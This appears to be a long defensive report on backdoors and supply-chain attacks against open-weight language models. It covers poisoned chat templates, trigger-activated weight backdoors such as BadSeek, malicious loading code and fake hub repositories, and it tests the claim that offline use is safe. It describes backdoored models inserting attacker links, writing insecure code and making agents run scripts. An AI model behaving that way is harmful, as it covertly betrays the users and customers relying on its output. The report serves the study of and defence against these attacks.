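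Haselhorst and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they examined an early DeepSeek model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B for political censorship. On sensitive Chinese topics, Qwen's activations differed clearly from the reference model's, while DeepSeek's differed only slightly. A similar comparison of two Llama models showed no such difference, so the effect seems to come from how DeepSeek and Alibaba trained their models. The researchers stress that their comparison can't distinguish deliberately installed behaviour from other effects of training.

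Matsuoka proposes levels of evidence to distinguish these cases. A backdoor built in a laboratory shows that an attack is possible. Harmful behaviour in a model as its developer released it is evidence about that model, but does not establish intent. Only a confirmed malicious model or a real compromise counts as an attack in the wild. CrowdStrike's finding belongs at the middle level. Matsuoka also rejects a model's country of origin as evidence of a backdoor, since anyone who fine-tunes, converts or distributes a model could have added one.

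The model's behavior could be stronger evidence of intent. BadSeek always adds a link to the same domain, and ordinary training would not explain why it links to a stranger's server. Leaked training examples that pair a trigger with a harmful reply would be stronger still, but they would not show who was responsible, because the developer might have collected them from the web or bought them from a dishonest contractor.

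Someone deciding whether to use a model for coding often doesn't need to know whether a flaw in it was planted deliberately. Shankar notes that attackers can exploit unintended flaws too. Anyone who knows that a certain word makes a model write insecure code can try to get that word into a victim's prompts.

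## What each method requires of an attacker

A backdoor in the weights may be the hardest of these attacks to find, but how likely users are to encounter one depends on what each method requires of an attacker and on how well the easier methods already work.

Fogel and colleagues compare several attacks by eight properties an attacker would want, such as low cost, no need for access to training, and survival when the user reloads the model. They rate a poisoned chat template as having all eight. Poisoning a model during training has five, but it requires training access, changes the weights and costs more. Tampering with a system prompt clearly has only two, mainly because the attacker must already control the deployment.

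Two of these ratings are too favourable to the defender when the model is open-weight. Training access is a barrier for someone attacking a closed model, but anyone can download open weights and fine-tune a copy. Cost is a small barrier too. The poisoning experiment in Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* cost less than $100, and DeepSeek Flash edited simple backdoors into small models for about $1.74 each. The comparison also leaves out code that runs when a model loads, and it doesn't consider how easily a victim can repair the damage, which is a weakness of template attacks. A fuller comparison looks like this:

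| | Host or router | Code run at loading or set-up | Chat template | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position needed | Control of a server that handles requests | A place to publish files | A place to publish files | A place to publish files, or text that enters training data |
| Access to training | None | None | None | A downloaded copy is enough |
| Skill and cost | A service with customers; tampering is then easy | Ordinary malware skills | A few lines of text | Some machine-learning skill; a few dollars to about $100 in small experiments |
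| Network at the moment of harm | Always | For theft or further downloads, but not for damage to local files | For theft, but not for wrong answers or bad code | As for templates |
| Timing and target | Any customer at any moment | Whoever runs the code, when they run it | Anyone whose conversation contains the trigger | The same, but the trigger can also be a topic or a task |
| Persistence | Ends when the customer leaves | Malware can outlast the model | Travels with the file until someone replaces the template | Travels with the weights; later training may not remove it |
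| Traces | Mostly on the operator's machines | Readable code, odd processes and connections | Readable text in the file | Altered numbers, and bad output after the trigger |

The three methods that work through files are all cheap, so how quickly and reliably they work matters more to an attacker than what they cost. Code that runs during loading can send back passwords within minutes. A backdoor that steals data through an agent succeeds only if the victim uses the model, connects it to the right tools and supplies the trigger, and the model then responds as the attacker intended. If each of these four conditions were met half the time, independently of the others, the attack would succeed for one download in sixteen.

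A host has the most control over timing. It can see which customer sent a request, tamper with one reply and behave honestly afterwards. An attacker who publishes a malicious file gives up most of this control, although the file can fetch instructions from a server that the attacker updates. An attacker who puts a trigger in the weights can select victims by what they are discussing, but can't remove the trigger from copies that people have already downloaded.

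Attackers whose code runs when a model loads can largely choose whether their malware persists. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake Privacy Filter used a scheduled task to start its malware with high privileges, then deleted the task before the computer could restart. The malware needed to run only once to steal the passwords. Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir*, a Turkish report on malicious add-ons for the coding agent Claude Code, describes malware that set up four scheduled tasks to restart itself after every reboot. Deleting the download would not remove such malware, whereas a poisoned template or a backdoor in the weights does nothing more once the user stops running the model.

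### What four kinds of attacker can do

The operator of a hosting service can read prompts, edit replies and swap models without altering any published file. It could also serve a model with a poisoned template or backdoored weights, but would gain little, because adding a hidden instruction to the prompt has much the same effect and the operator can remove it a minute later. These attacks affect only the operator's customers, who can avoid them by running the model themselves. Customers who stay can audit replies for signs of a swapped model, but can't tell from them whether the operator stores their prompts.

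An anonymous uploader can publish malicious code, a poisoned template or altered weights, separately or together, but can't see anyone's prompts or change the developer's own repository. The uploader's main problem is persuading people to download the files. Users who take every file from the original developer avoid this attacker. Those who need a smaller version than the developer offers can convert the original themselves, or choose a packager with a known history and compare the template with the original. Hub scans help against known malware but do little against poisoned templates or altered weights.

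The original developer can do everything an uploader can and also controls the pre-training data. Comparing the release with the original, or checking its signature, does not help when the developer is the attacker. A malicious developer would have good reason to put the attack in the weights, because outsiders can read a popular model's code and template and would probably notice an attack there.

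Developers also have the most to lose. An uploader who gets caught can open another account, while a company could lose its customers and face legal action. A very narrow trigger would make the backdoor less likely to be discovered. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical in which an intelligence agency secretly works with a large technology company, or infiltrates Hugging Face, to put backdoored weights into a popular model. The backdoor would respond only to certain system prompts, so most users would never encounter it. Shankar offers no evidence that anyone has done this. A single employee or data contractor could also act without the company's knowledge. Internal checks on data and training runs could stop an insider, but if the company itself is dishonest, users can only test the model's behaviour and restrict what it can reach.

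Someone who can only place text on the web can reach a model's weights through its pre-training data, but cannot change a server, a template or a file on a hub. Even if a few hundred documents are enough, as Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest, the attack still depends on a developer collecting the pages, filters not removing them, and later training not weakening the effect. The attacker would also wait months for the model to appear, without knowing which company had used the text or who would run the model. The main defence is careful selection of training data, which only the developer can do.

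The same outsider can do more with a model that already has a weakness. They can publish a web page containing the trigger for someone else's backdoor, if they know it, or a prompt injection, which works as soon as an agent reads the page. Prompt injection is therefore a much more practical attack than poisoning for most people who can only publish text.

### How a malicious model reaches its users

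Imitating a known name is the simplest way to find victims. The Hacker News lists the names of the six repositories related to the fake Privacy Filter. One offered a supposed "DeepSeek-V4-Pro". Another had a name that combined Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with "Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled", so it would turn up in searches for either Qwen or Claude models. Such names are hard to judge because honest users also publish modified models under long names that combine those of other models. The name of the publishing account is a better guide than the repository name.

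An attacker may also be able to reuse an abandoned account name. Programs usually fetch a model by its account and repository names. If an owner deletes the account and the hub lets someone else register its name, the new owner can publish a different model at the old address. Any program that fetches the newest version would then download the attacker's files, while a program that pins an earlier version would fail with an error because the new repository doesn't contain it.

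"Uncensored" re-releases are especially good cover for an attacker. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, the most common kind, in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and one tool can make such a model in a few minutes. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July more than 6,500 models were tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic".

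The "uncensored" label gives an attacker an innocent explanation for weights that differ from the original, though the vast majority of models with that label may contain nothing beyond the advertised change. Both accounts in Düzgün's November 2026 scan offered uncensored models, as did one of the six repositories related to the fake Privacy Filter.

An attacker who takes over an account gains a reputation that its owner spent years building. In the campaign that Tamindir describes, one of the attackers used a stolen access key belonging to the developer Akagi201 to add malicious files to 20 genuine repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The security company AIR Security had counted 487 malicious public repositories in the campaign by 26 November 2026, and 413 copies stayed online after GitHub's record of the attacker's account was gone.

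That happened on GitHub, but a stolen key with permission to change a model repository would allow the same thing on a model hub. Malware that steals developers' credentials can therefore enable another attack. Pinning an approved version protects users until they update, but checking the account name doesn't help because the name is genuine.

An attacker who broke into the hub itself could in principle alter models from many developers at once. Intruders did get into Hugging Face in July 2026, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with public models, and the company verified that its own published software was clean.

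An attacker may need only a weakness in one of a hub's services, not a full breach of the hub. Hugging Face runs a tool that converts models to safetensors and proposes the new file to the repository's owner. The security company HiddenLayer found a way to hijack this tool and send malicious proposals, according to TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue*. An owner might well accept what looked like the hub's proposal to switch to a safer format. The new file could not run code while loading, but its weights could differ from the original's.

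A checksum on the hub's own page offers little protection if the hub is breached, because an intruder might change the checksum along with the file. Developers can publish checksums elsewhere or sign files with a key that the hub doesn't hold. Users can also keep a copy from before the breach. After the July intrusion, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig advised organisations to back up model weights as rigorously as databases, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

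### What scans of public repositories have found

The most common malicious models in public scans contain code. JFrog (2026) identified 495 models on Hugging Face with working attacks, including some that opened a reverse shell or collected credentials. The company also found 969 malicious add-ons for AI agents on two other sites, and says it filtered many false alarms out of that count.

Some of the models in such counts are probably tests by security researchers. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes an older scan in which about 20% of the flagged models opened a reverse shell. One of them, goober2, tried to connect to an outside address and appeared to come from a South Korean research network, as did many other flagged models. A working attack in a public repository still endangers anyone who loads it, but it is weaker evidence of criminal activity than a case like the fake Privacy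 Filter.

Poisoned templates were first demonstrated in the laboratory and are now in real use. Hodgkinson found none in January 2026, Düzgün found five in November, and the undated *Canary* audit counted 24. These counts are tiny compared with the millions of models on the hub, and they depend heavily on how well a scanner recognises a bad template.

*BadTemplate* (2026) tested GPT-4o as the scanner, asking it five times for each poisoned template whether the template contained malicious instructions. It missed the vast majority, and on three of the datasets it caught none. Hugging Face's own checks missed the attack entirely. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better. An instruction to give one wrong label can look much like a legitimate instruction about how to classify text, so it is harder to spot than a command that downloads a program.

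A host's misconduct leaves nothing in a public repository, so evidence of it comes from audits instead of repository scans. *Real Money, Fake Models* audited reseller endpoints and found that nearly half failed the model check. That rate is far higher than any repository scan has found, but the audit selected undocumented resellers, while the scans covered everything on a hub. Comparing the rates therefore doesn't show which attack is more common.

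As of early December 2026, the scans and incident reports described so far include no confirmed case of a deliberate, hidden backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. The confirmed examples are experiments or open demonstrations. Shankar put BadSeek on Hugging Face under a name that signals something is wrong with it, and Gaperon's developers disclosed the harmless backdoors they had planted. Shankar wrote in February 2025 that it was unknown whether models like DeepSeek R1 contained backdoors.

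A commenter on Shankar's post said that open models "definitely" had backdoors, and cited Anthropic's research from a year earlier. But in that research Anthropic planted the backdoors itself, so the work makes a real attack more plausible but doesn't show that one has happened.

### What a scanner can count

Each scan counts only what it can detect. If *n* malicious models of a certain kind exist and a scanner detects each one with probability *d*, it will find about

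*n* × *d*

of them. A high count therefore shows that an attack exists, but a low count says little about *n* unless *d* is known. If *d* is zero, the scanner will find nothing whether there are no malicious models or a thousand.

Most of these scans have a *d* close to zero for backdoors in the weights. According to *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, JFrog's scanner looks for models that execute code while loading, then checks whether that code is malicious. It covers nine file types but not safetensors, the hub's default format, so it never examines weights stored that way. Hodgkinson also deliberately excluded weights and training data from the Splunk investigation.

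Even two malware scanners can disagree. JFrog notes that Hugging Face sometimes marks harmless models as dangerous and misses malicious ones. The gap between JFrog's 495 models and Düzgün's five does not show that attacks became rarer, because Düzgün reported on malicious GGUF files, while JFrog's scanner also reads pickle files and several other formats in which loading can run code. Hugging Face also disables malicious models after people report them, so a later scan will miss some that an earlier one counted.

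Victims can discover an attack without a scanner by noticing the damage. If a popular coding model had been adding the same unfamiliar web address to thousands of programs, some developer would probably have asked where it came from. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence against a crude backdoor in a widely used model, but it is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that acts only for one company or inserts flaws resembling the mistakes a clean model makes.

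### Rare, or merely unseen

One explanation for the missing cases is that attackers don't need to alter weights. In late November 2026, criminals created at least 3,501 pages on Hugging Face advertising cheats for games such as Roblox, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The pages led visitors through GitHub to a site with instructions to paste a command into Windows. The command installed a program that stole their passwords. The attackers used Hugging Face only for its reputation and its visitors. They also made at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty.

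This campaign needed no knowledge of machine learning. Its organisers seemed to expect the hub to remove the pages within days, and they made more. Someone who can steal passwords this way gains little by training a backdoor and waiting for a stranger to trigger it. The fake Privacy Filter fits the same pattern, as do the hundreds of models in which JFrog found malicious code.

The timdedid models fit it less well. Their creator wanted a model to give commands to an agent, as ProjectDiscovery's experimental backdoor did through the weights. So criminals are already trying to profit from a model's behaviour. They have used templates so far, perhaps because a template takes minutes to edit and hubs don't check it properly. If hubs began to catch poisoned templates, criminals could train the same behaviour into the weights, which would cost little more and would survive a change of template.

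The other explanation is that embedded attacks exist and nobody has seen them. The attackers most likely to want one, such as intelligence agencies, can wait years for a single target and would choose a trigger that ordinary users never supply. Running models locally also makes discovery harder. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) points out that a cloud provider's usage logs don't cover a model that someone runs locally. A provider might notice that a model behaves strangely for a few customers, but people who host their own models see only their own cases and may take each one for an ordinary mistake.

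This argument's weakness is that it would sound just as convincing if no such backdoor existed. Good hiding places and capable attackers show that an attack is possible, but they aren't evidence that one has happened. It would be wrong to assume that a particular model is backdoored just because nobody can prove it isn't.

The first explanation fits the evidence better for ordinary crime. Criminals have left plenty of traces of other attacks on the same hubs, and many of those attacks make money faster and more reliably. For a patient attacker with a specific target, the public record gives little basis for choosing between the two explanations. A hobbyist who wants help with a small program can therefore reasonably worry most about malicious files, while a defence ministry or a bank has more reason to take a hidden backdoor seriously before anyone has documented one.

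## Whether running a model offline makes it safe

People who trust downloaded models often put their case in one sentence: the weights are open and the model runs offline, so it is safe. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The weights are public, so someone would have found any hidden behaviour.
2. The file comes from a known developer, who would not attack its own users.
3. A model on an offline machine can send nothing out.
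4. A model that can send nothing out can do no harm.

These premises form two separate arguments. Public weights and a known developer are reasons to think that the model is clean, while the lack of a network connection suggests that even a backdoored model would do no harm. Either argument would be enough if it worked, so a critic has to show both that the weights could contain a backdoor and how that backdoor could hurt anyone from a disconnected machine.

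### Public weights and outside scrutiny

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The letter, as published on Microsoft's website, says that, as with open-source software, a broad community can examine how these models behave, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also credits open weights with allowing widespread red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

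Publishing a backdoored model also creates a lasting risk for the attacker. Once other people have copies, the attacker can't withdraw the evidence, and someone may examine it years later with better tools.

Open-weight models are harder to inspect than open-source software, because nobody can read weights the way reviewers read source code. The AI ethics engineer Nell Watson argues in ITPro's *The pros and cons of open source AI for business* that how well anyone can audit a model depends on which of its layers are open. Researchers can still test the weights, but even in experiments the best scanners miss some backdoors.

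How far a clean result should reassure a user depends on how good the search was. Suppose the user first thinks a model has a backdoor with probability *p*, and a search would find such a backdoor with probability *d*. If the search never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If the probability of a backdoor starts at 1%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to about 0.1% if the search had a 90% chance of success, but only to about 0.9% if it had a 10% chance. A model's popularity raises *d* only if people search in different ways, because a thousand users running the same benchmarks will all miss the same trigger.

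Companies that host other developers' models face the same limits. Microsoft put DeepSeek R1 through red teaming, automated behavioural tests and security reviews before offering it to customers, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. But Microsoft says no scan can detect every malicious action, and tells customers to decide for themselves which developers to trust, as they would with any third-party software.

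A model running offline can stay vulnerable after others have found and fixed a problem. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argues in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that vulnerabilities in open models are visible to everyone, which also lets people repair them. Repairing weights usually means that someone retrains the model and users download it again, but an offline machine doesn't receive the warning or the new file until a person brings them.

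### What a signature proves about a known developer

The second premise is stronger than simple trust in a name because a well-known developer has customers and a reputation to lose, and cryptography can show that a file came from that developer.

Changing a single weight in a file completely changes its checksum under the common SHA-256 function, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same checksum. The University of Oxford tells its staff to compare a download's checksum with the value in the original repository and to discard the file if they differ. A match shows that the two files are identical, but it doesn't show who made them.

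A digital signature adds the maker's identity. The developer computes the checksum and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a specification for signing models, with contributions from people at Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies. The security company HiddenLayer, which also contributed, says the method works for any model format and for collections of files, so one signature can cover the chat template and any Python code as well as the weights. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue and says it was the first major model hub to do so.

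An intruder who swapped a template on a hub could not forge the developer's signature without the developer's private key. But the specification also accepts self-signed certificates, so whoever uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have validly signed every file in it. To rule this out, users have to check that the signing key belongs to OpenAI as well as that the signature is valid.

Even the right signature shows only who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the publisher was honest or that the training data was clean. Google (2025) warns that an outsider or a malicious insider could tamper with a model as it moves through the stages of development and the hubs that store it between them. If a developer signs only the finished model, the signature also covers any problems introduced earlier. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called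 the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of a model's history. Such records could help investigators find when a model was changed, but a developer can still sign a poisoned dataset.

A released model may also depend on developers other than the one named on it. Modern models can inherit weights, tokenizers, synthetic training data and "teacher" models from several organisations. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* calls this provenance entanglement. For example, public documentation shows that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights. Someone who chose one of these because they trusted NVIDIA and not Alibaba would still be relying on Alibaba's training. A genuine NVIDIA signature would not rule out a backdoor in the Qwen weights that had survived NVIDIA's further training.

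### The guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA

Microsoft announced its joint guidance with NVIDIA for companies on 16 October 2026 in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). According to Help Net Security, they advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking a model's signature before testing it. They explain, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model has no signature, they want the company to record its integrity as an open risk.

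This order makes sense because a test result applies only to the file tested. The two companies also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance on tasks, so a copy that works well may still have been modified. But a signature doesn't establish how a model behaves. A correctly signed model with a backdoor would pass the first check, and the later tests would probably miss the trigger.

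The guidance sorts 30 types of risk into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias). It says the risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, and does not treat open weights as dangerous in themselves. It acknowledges that checks before deployment can't eliminate every problem, so companies should keep watching for new misuse techniques, newly reported vulnerabilities and changes to the repositories that distribute a model. Nobody can do this from an isolated machine, so someone has to do it from a connected one.

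In December NVIDIA followed up with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that combines shared risk definitions with tests and further training, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The tools can show how a model responds to harmful and legitimate requests but, by the companies' own reasoning, can't show where a file came from.

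Developers themselves have not always documented provenance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compared what popular models' technical reports cover. The reports on Microsoft's Phi-4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, both older than the joint guidance, each had a paragraph on selecting safe training data but did not mention model provenance.

Oxford is stricter and requires its staff to stop if they can't trace where a model came from and what data it was trained on. Taken literally, this would rule out most open-weight models, including signed ones, because their developers don't publish the training data in full.

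### What can leave an offline machine

The third premise is nearly true of a machine that never connects to anything. NTIA, a US government agency, notes that people can run a model on their own hardware without sharing data with its developer, which can be important in health care and finance. TechTarget's *Rethink the AI stack* recommends air-gapped models, which run on machines with no link to outside networks, because they prevent "outbound data leaks".

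Many machines that people call offline are only disconnected temporarily. If someone loads a malicious pickle file on a laptop in flight mode, the file's code can copy stored passwords to a hidden file and send them when the laptop reconnects. A server without internet access may still reach other machines inside the company, one of which may be connected to the internet. Working offline prevents such leaks only if the machine stays disconnected until someone wipes it.

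The model's output also leaves the machine, because people copy it. A backdoored coding model could in principle take a password from its prompt and hide it inside a random-looking string in the code it writes. If the company later published the code, the attacker could read the password. This would be slow and unreliable, and none of the attacks described so far used it. The much greater risk is that copied output can do harm directly.

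### A coding assistant on an isolated machine

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight coding model and uses a drive to copy it to a machine that is kept permanently offline. The company's developers use the model to write pages for an online shop. They copy the finished code to another drive and install it on the company's public website.

| Attack | On the isolated machine | After the code goes live |
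| --- | --- | --- |
| A host stores prompts or edits replies | Impossible without an outside host | No effect |
| Loading code steals passwords | The code runs but can't send them | No effect, unless the malware gets out on the drive |
| Loading code fetches further malware | The download fails | No effect |
| The template or weights make an agent download and run a script | The agent tries, and the download fails | No effect |
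| The template or weights add a link to the attacker's script | The link goes into the code | Customers' browsers load the script |
| The weights add a security flaw | The flaw goes into the code | Anyone who finds the flaw can exploit it |

Infrastructure attacks by an outside host end completely, since the company now runs the model itself.

Most attacks through loading code lose their second stage offline, but the first stage can still delete files or change the programs the developers are writing. It could also copy itself to the drive. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, spread on USB drives to reach machines with no internet connection. Mir2k's models would have got slightly further than most of these attacks, because their trojan was already inside the downloaded file. A user who followed the model's instructions could have unpacked the trojan without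 a network, though the attacker could not then have controlled it remotely.

An agent's malicious tool calls often fail offline too. ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model stole credentials by downloading a script, which it could not have done without a network connection. But a tool call that deletes the project's files would still work.

Running the model offline does not stop BadSeek's attack. The model writes a link to the attacker's script into the code it generates, which requires no network connection. The browser of every customer who later opens the online shop fetches the script, and that request also reveals to the attacker where the code was deployed. An altered chat template can produce the same link, so isolation doesn't stop every inference-time attack either.

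A security flaw doesn't even need a link. The models that wrote insecure code only after quantisation would have written the same code on a disconnected machine. The attacker then has the harder task of finding out which websites contain the flaw. A misspelled package name, one of Shankar's examples, does nothing on the isolated machine, but when the company builds the shop on a connected one, the build program may download the attacker's package.

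Isolation does help the reviewers. Shankar objected to code review because developers may run malicious code before anyone reads it. If they first run it on a second isolated machine that records attempted connections, the attacker's linked script can't load and the machine logs the failed request, but a subtle flaw in the code won't show up in that log.

So the fourth premise is false whenever someone outside the machine relies on the model's output. It can also be false inside an isolated network. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical intelligence-agency attack in which a foreign adversary adopts the backdoored model in an air-gapped military setting, and the backdoor sabotages a uranium enrichment plant. A commenter suggested a subtler attack, in which a model recognises a decision-maker in a war zone and gives advice that creates 5 to 10% more logistics work.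 Neither attack requires data to leave the network, though both are thought experiments.

### A moderation filter and a private note-taker

A model used as a moderation filter reads each message that people submit to a website and returns a single decision, to allow or block it. The model could run on a server that has no internet access and exchanges only messages and decisions with the website. An attacker who knows the backdoor's trigger can still put it in a message, which the website delivers to the model. The attacker can tell that the backdoor worked when the message appears on the website.

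*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) measured this kind of attack on NanoJev, one of a family of models that applications use to make decisions. The researchers fine-tuned it with two training methods and two triggers, the letters "cf" and the phrase "james bond". With 10% of the training examples poisoned, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen decision in 92.9% to 100% of tests, compared with 2.0% for the original model. The backdoored models also had higher overall accuracy, between 90.4% and 93.2% compared with 84.0% for the original, so a customer choosing by accuracy would have preferred one of them. Accuracy presumably rose because the fine-tuning also taught the model its task.

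Running a model offline is safe enough for most people who use it on a permanently disconnected laptop to summarise personal notes that nobody else reads. The model can't send the notes anywhere, no stranger can submit a trigger, and the summaries don't go into another system. An attacker could still make the summaries wrong or, through malicious loading code, destroy the notes, but would gain almost nothing. Offline use is less safe if the notes are a doctor's records, because a wrong summary could change a patient's treatment even though no data leaves the laptop.

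### Compared with a closed model

Closed models can contain backdoors too. Their developers train on web text and buy data from contractors, and a dishonest employee could tamper with the weights. The July letter warns that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. This is a reason for caution but not evidence that any closed model has a backdoor. Many of the letter's signatories also have a commercial interest in open models.

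Their opponents also have commercial interests. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's top sales executive outside the US, said in October 2026 that "by definition, there's more risk" with open models. Bergen and Mackenzie note in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks* that Anthropic faced growing competition from such models ahead of its expected public listing.

Much of this dispute concerns a different danger, that criminals will use the models. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because people can bypass them. But the ability to bypass a model's safeguards is little evidence of whether the model will attack its own user.

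Any backdoor in a model's weights is present whether the developer hosts the model or the user downloads it. Downloading adds the risk of malicious code in the package, but running the model on an isolated machine keeps the user's data away from an outside operator and prevents most data theft. Someone who distrusts a developer's download therefore has no good reason to feel safer typing secrets into the same developer's chat service.

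A user who holds the weights can also scan them for backdoors. The weights stay fixed, as Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* notes, whereas the provider of a closed model can change it after a customer has finished testing. Customers of an established closed service, however, avoid anonymous packagers, and the provider can repair a fault for everyone at once. These advantages depend on trusting the provider, since outsiders can't check the weights.

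### Matching the controls to the use

Users who can't show that a model is clean can still limit the harm it could do. The right limits depend on who acts on its output. Someone who uses a model to summarize private notes needs little more than a safe file format, a trusted chat template and a backup. They should also keep the original notes accessible to check important summaries.

For agents, Oxford recommends restricting tool calls, especially those that write to outside systems or make network requests, and keeping logs where the model can't read or change them. On an isolated machine, the dangerous tools are those that delete files, change other programs or control equipment. The model should only be able to propose calls, and a separate program with fixed rules should decide which to carry out.

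Human approval works best for short actions that a person can understand, such as deleting a folder or sending a payment. The person should see the exact command, not the model's description of it. In Fogel and colleagues' test, the coding agent left the malicious link out of its summary, so someone who approved the work from the summary would have missed it. Asking for approval too often is risky because people start to approve without reading.

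Code that will run elsewhere needs a check that doesn't depend on the model that wrote it. A simple program can extract every web address and package name from the code and block any that aren't on an approved list, which would catch BadSeek's link and most misspelled packages. For subtler flaws, a company can use human reviewers, ordinary security tools and a second model from another developer. Provenance entanglement can undermine the second model's review, because two models with different names may share the same base weights and the same backdoor.

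Nobody can review every decision of a busy moderation filter, but people can check a random sample of the messages it allows. If they check a share *r* and an attacker gets *m* triggered messages through, the chance that they see at least one is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*

Checking a 1% sample of messages gives about a 63% chance of seeing at least one of 100 triggered messages, but only a 1% chance if there is just one. Sampling can therefore expose a spam campaign but would probably miss a single fraudulent payment or phishing email. Where one wrong decision could cause serious harm, a second, unrelated check should examine every case before anyone acts on it.
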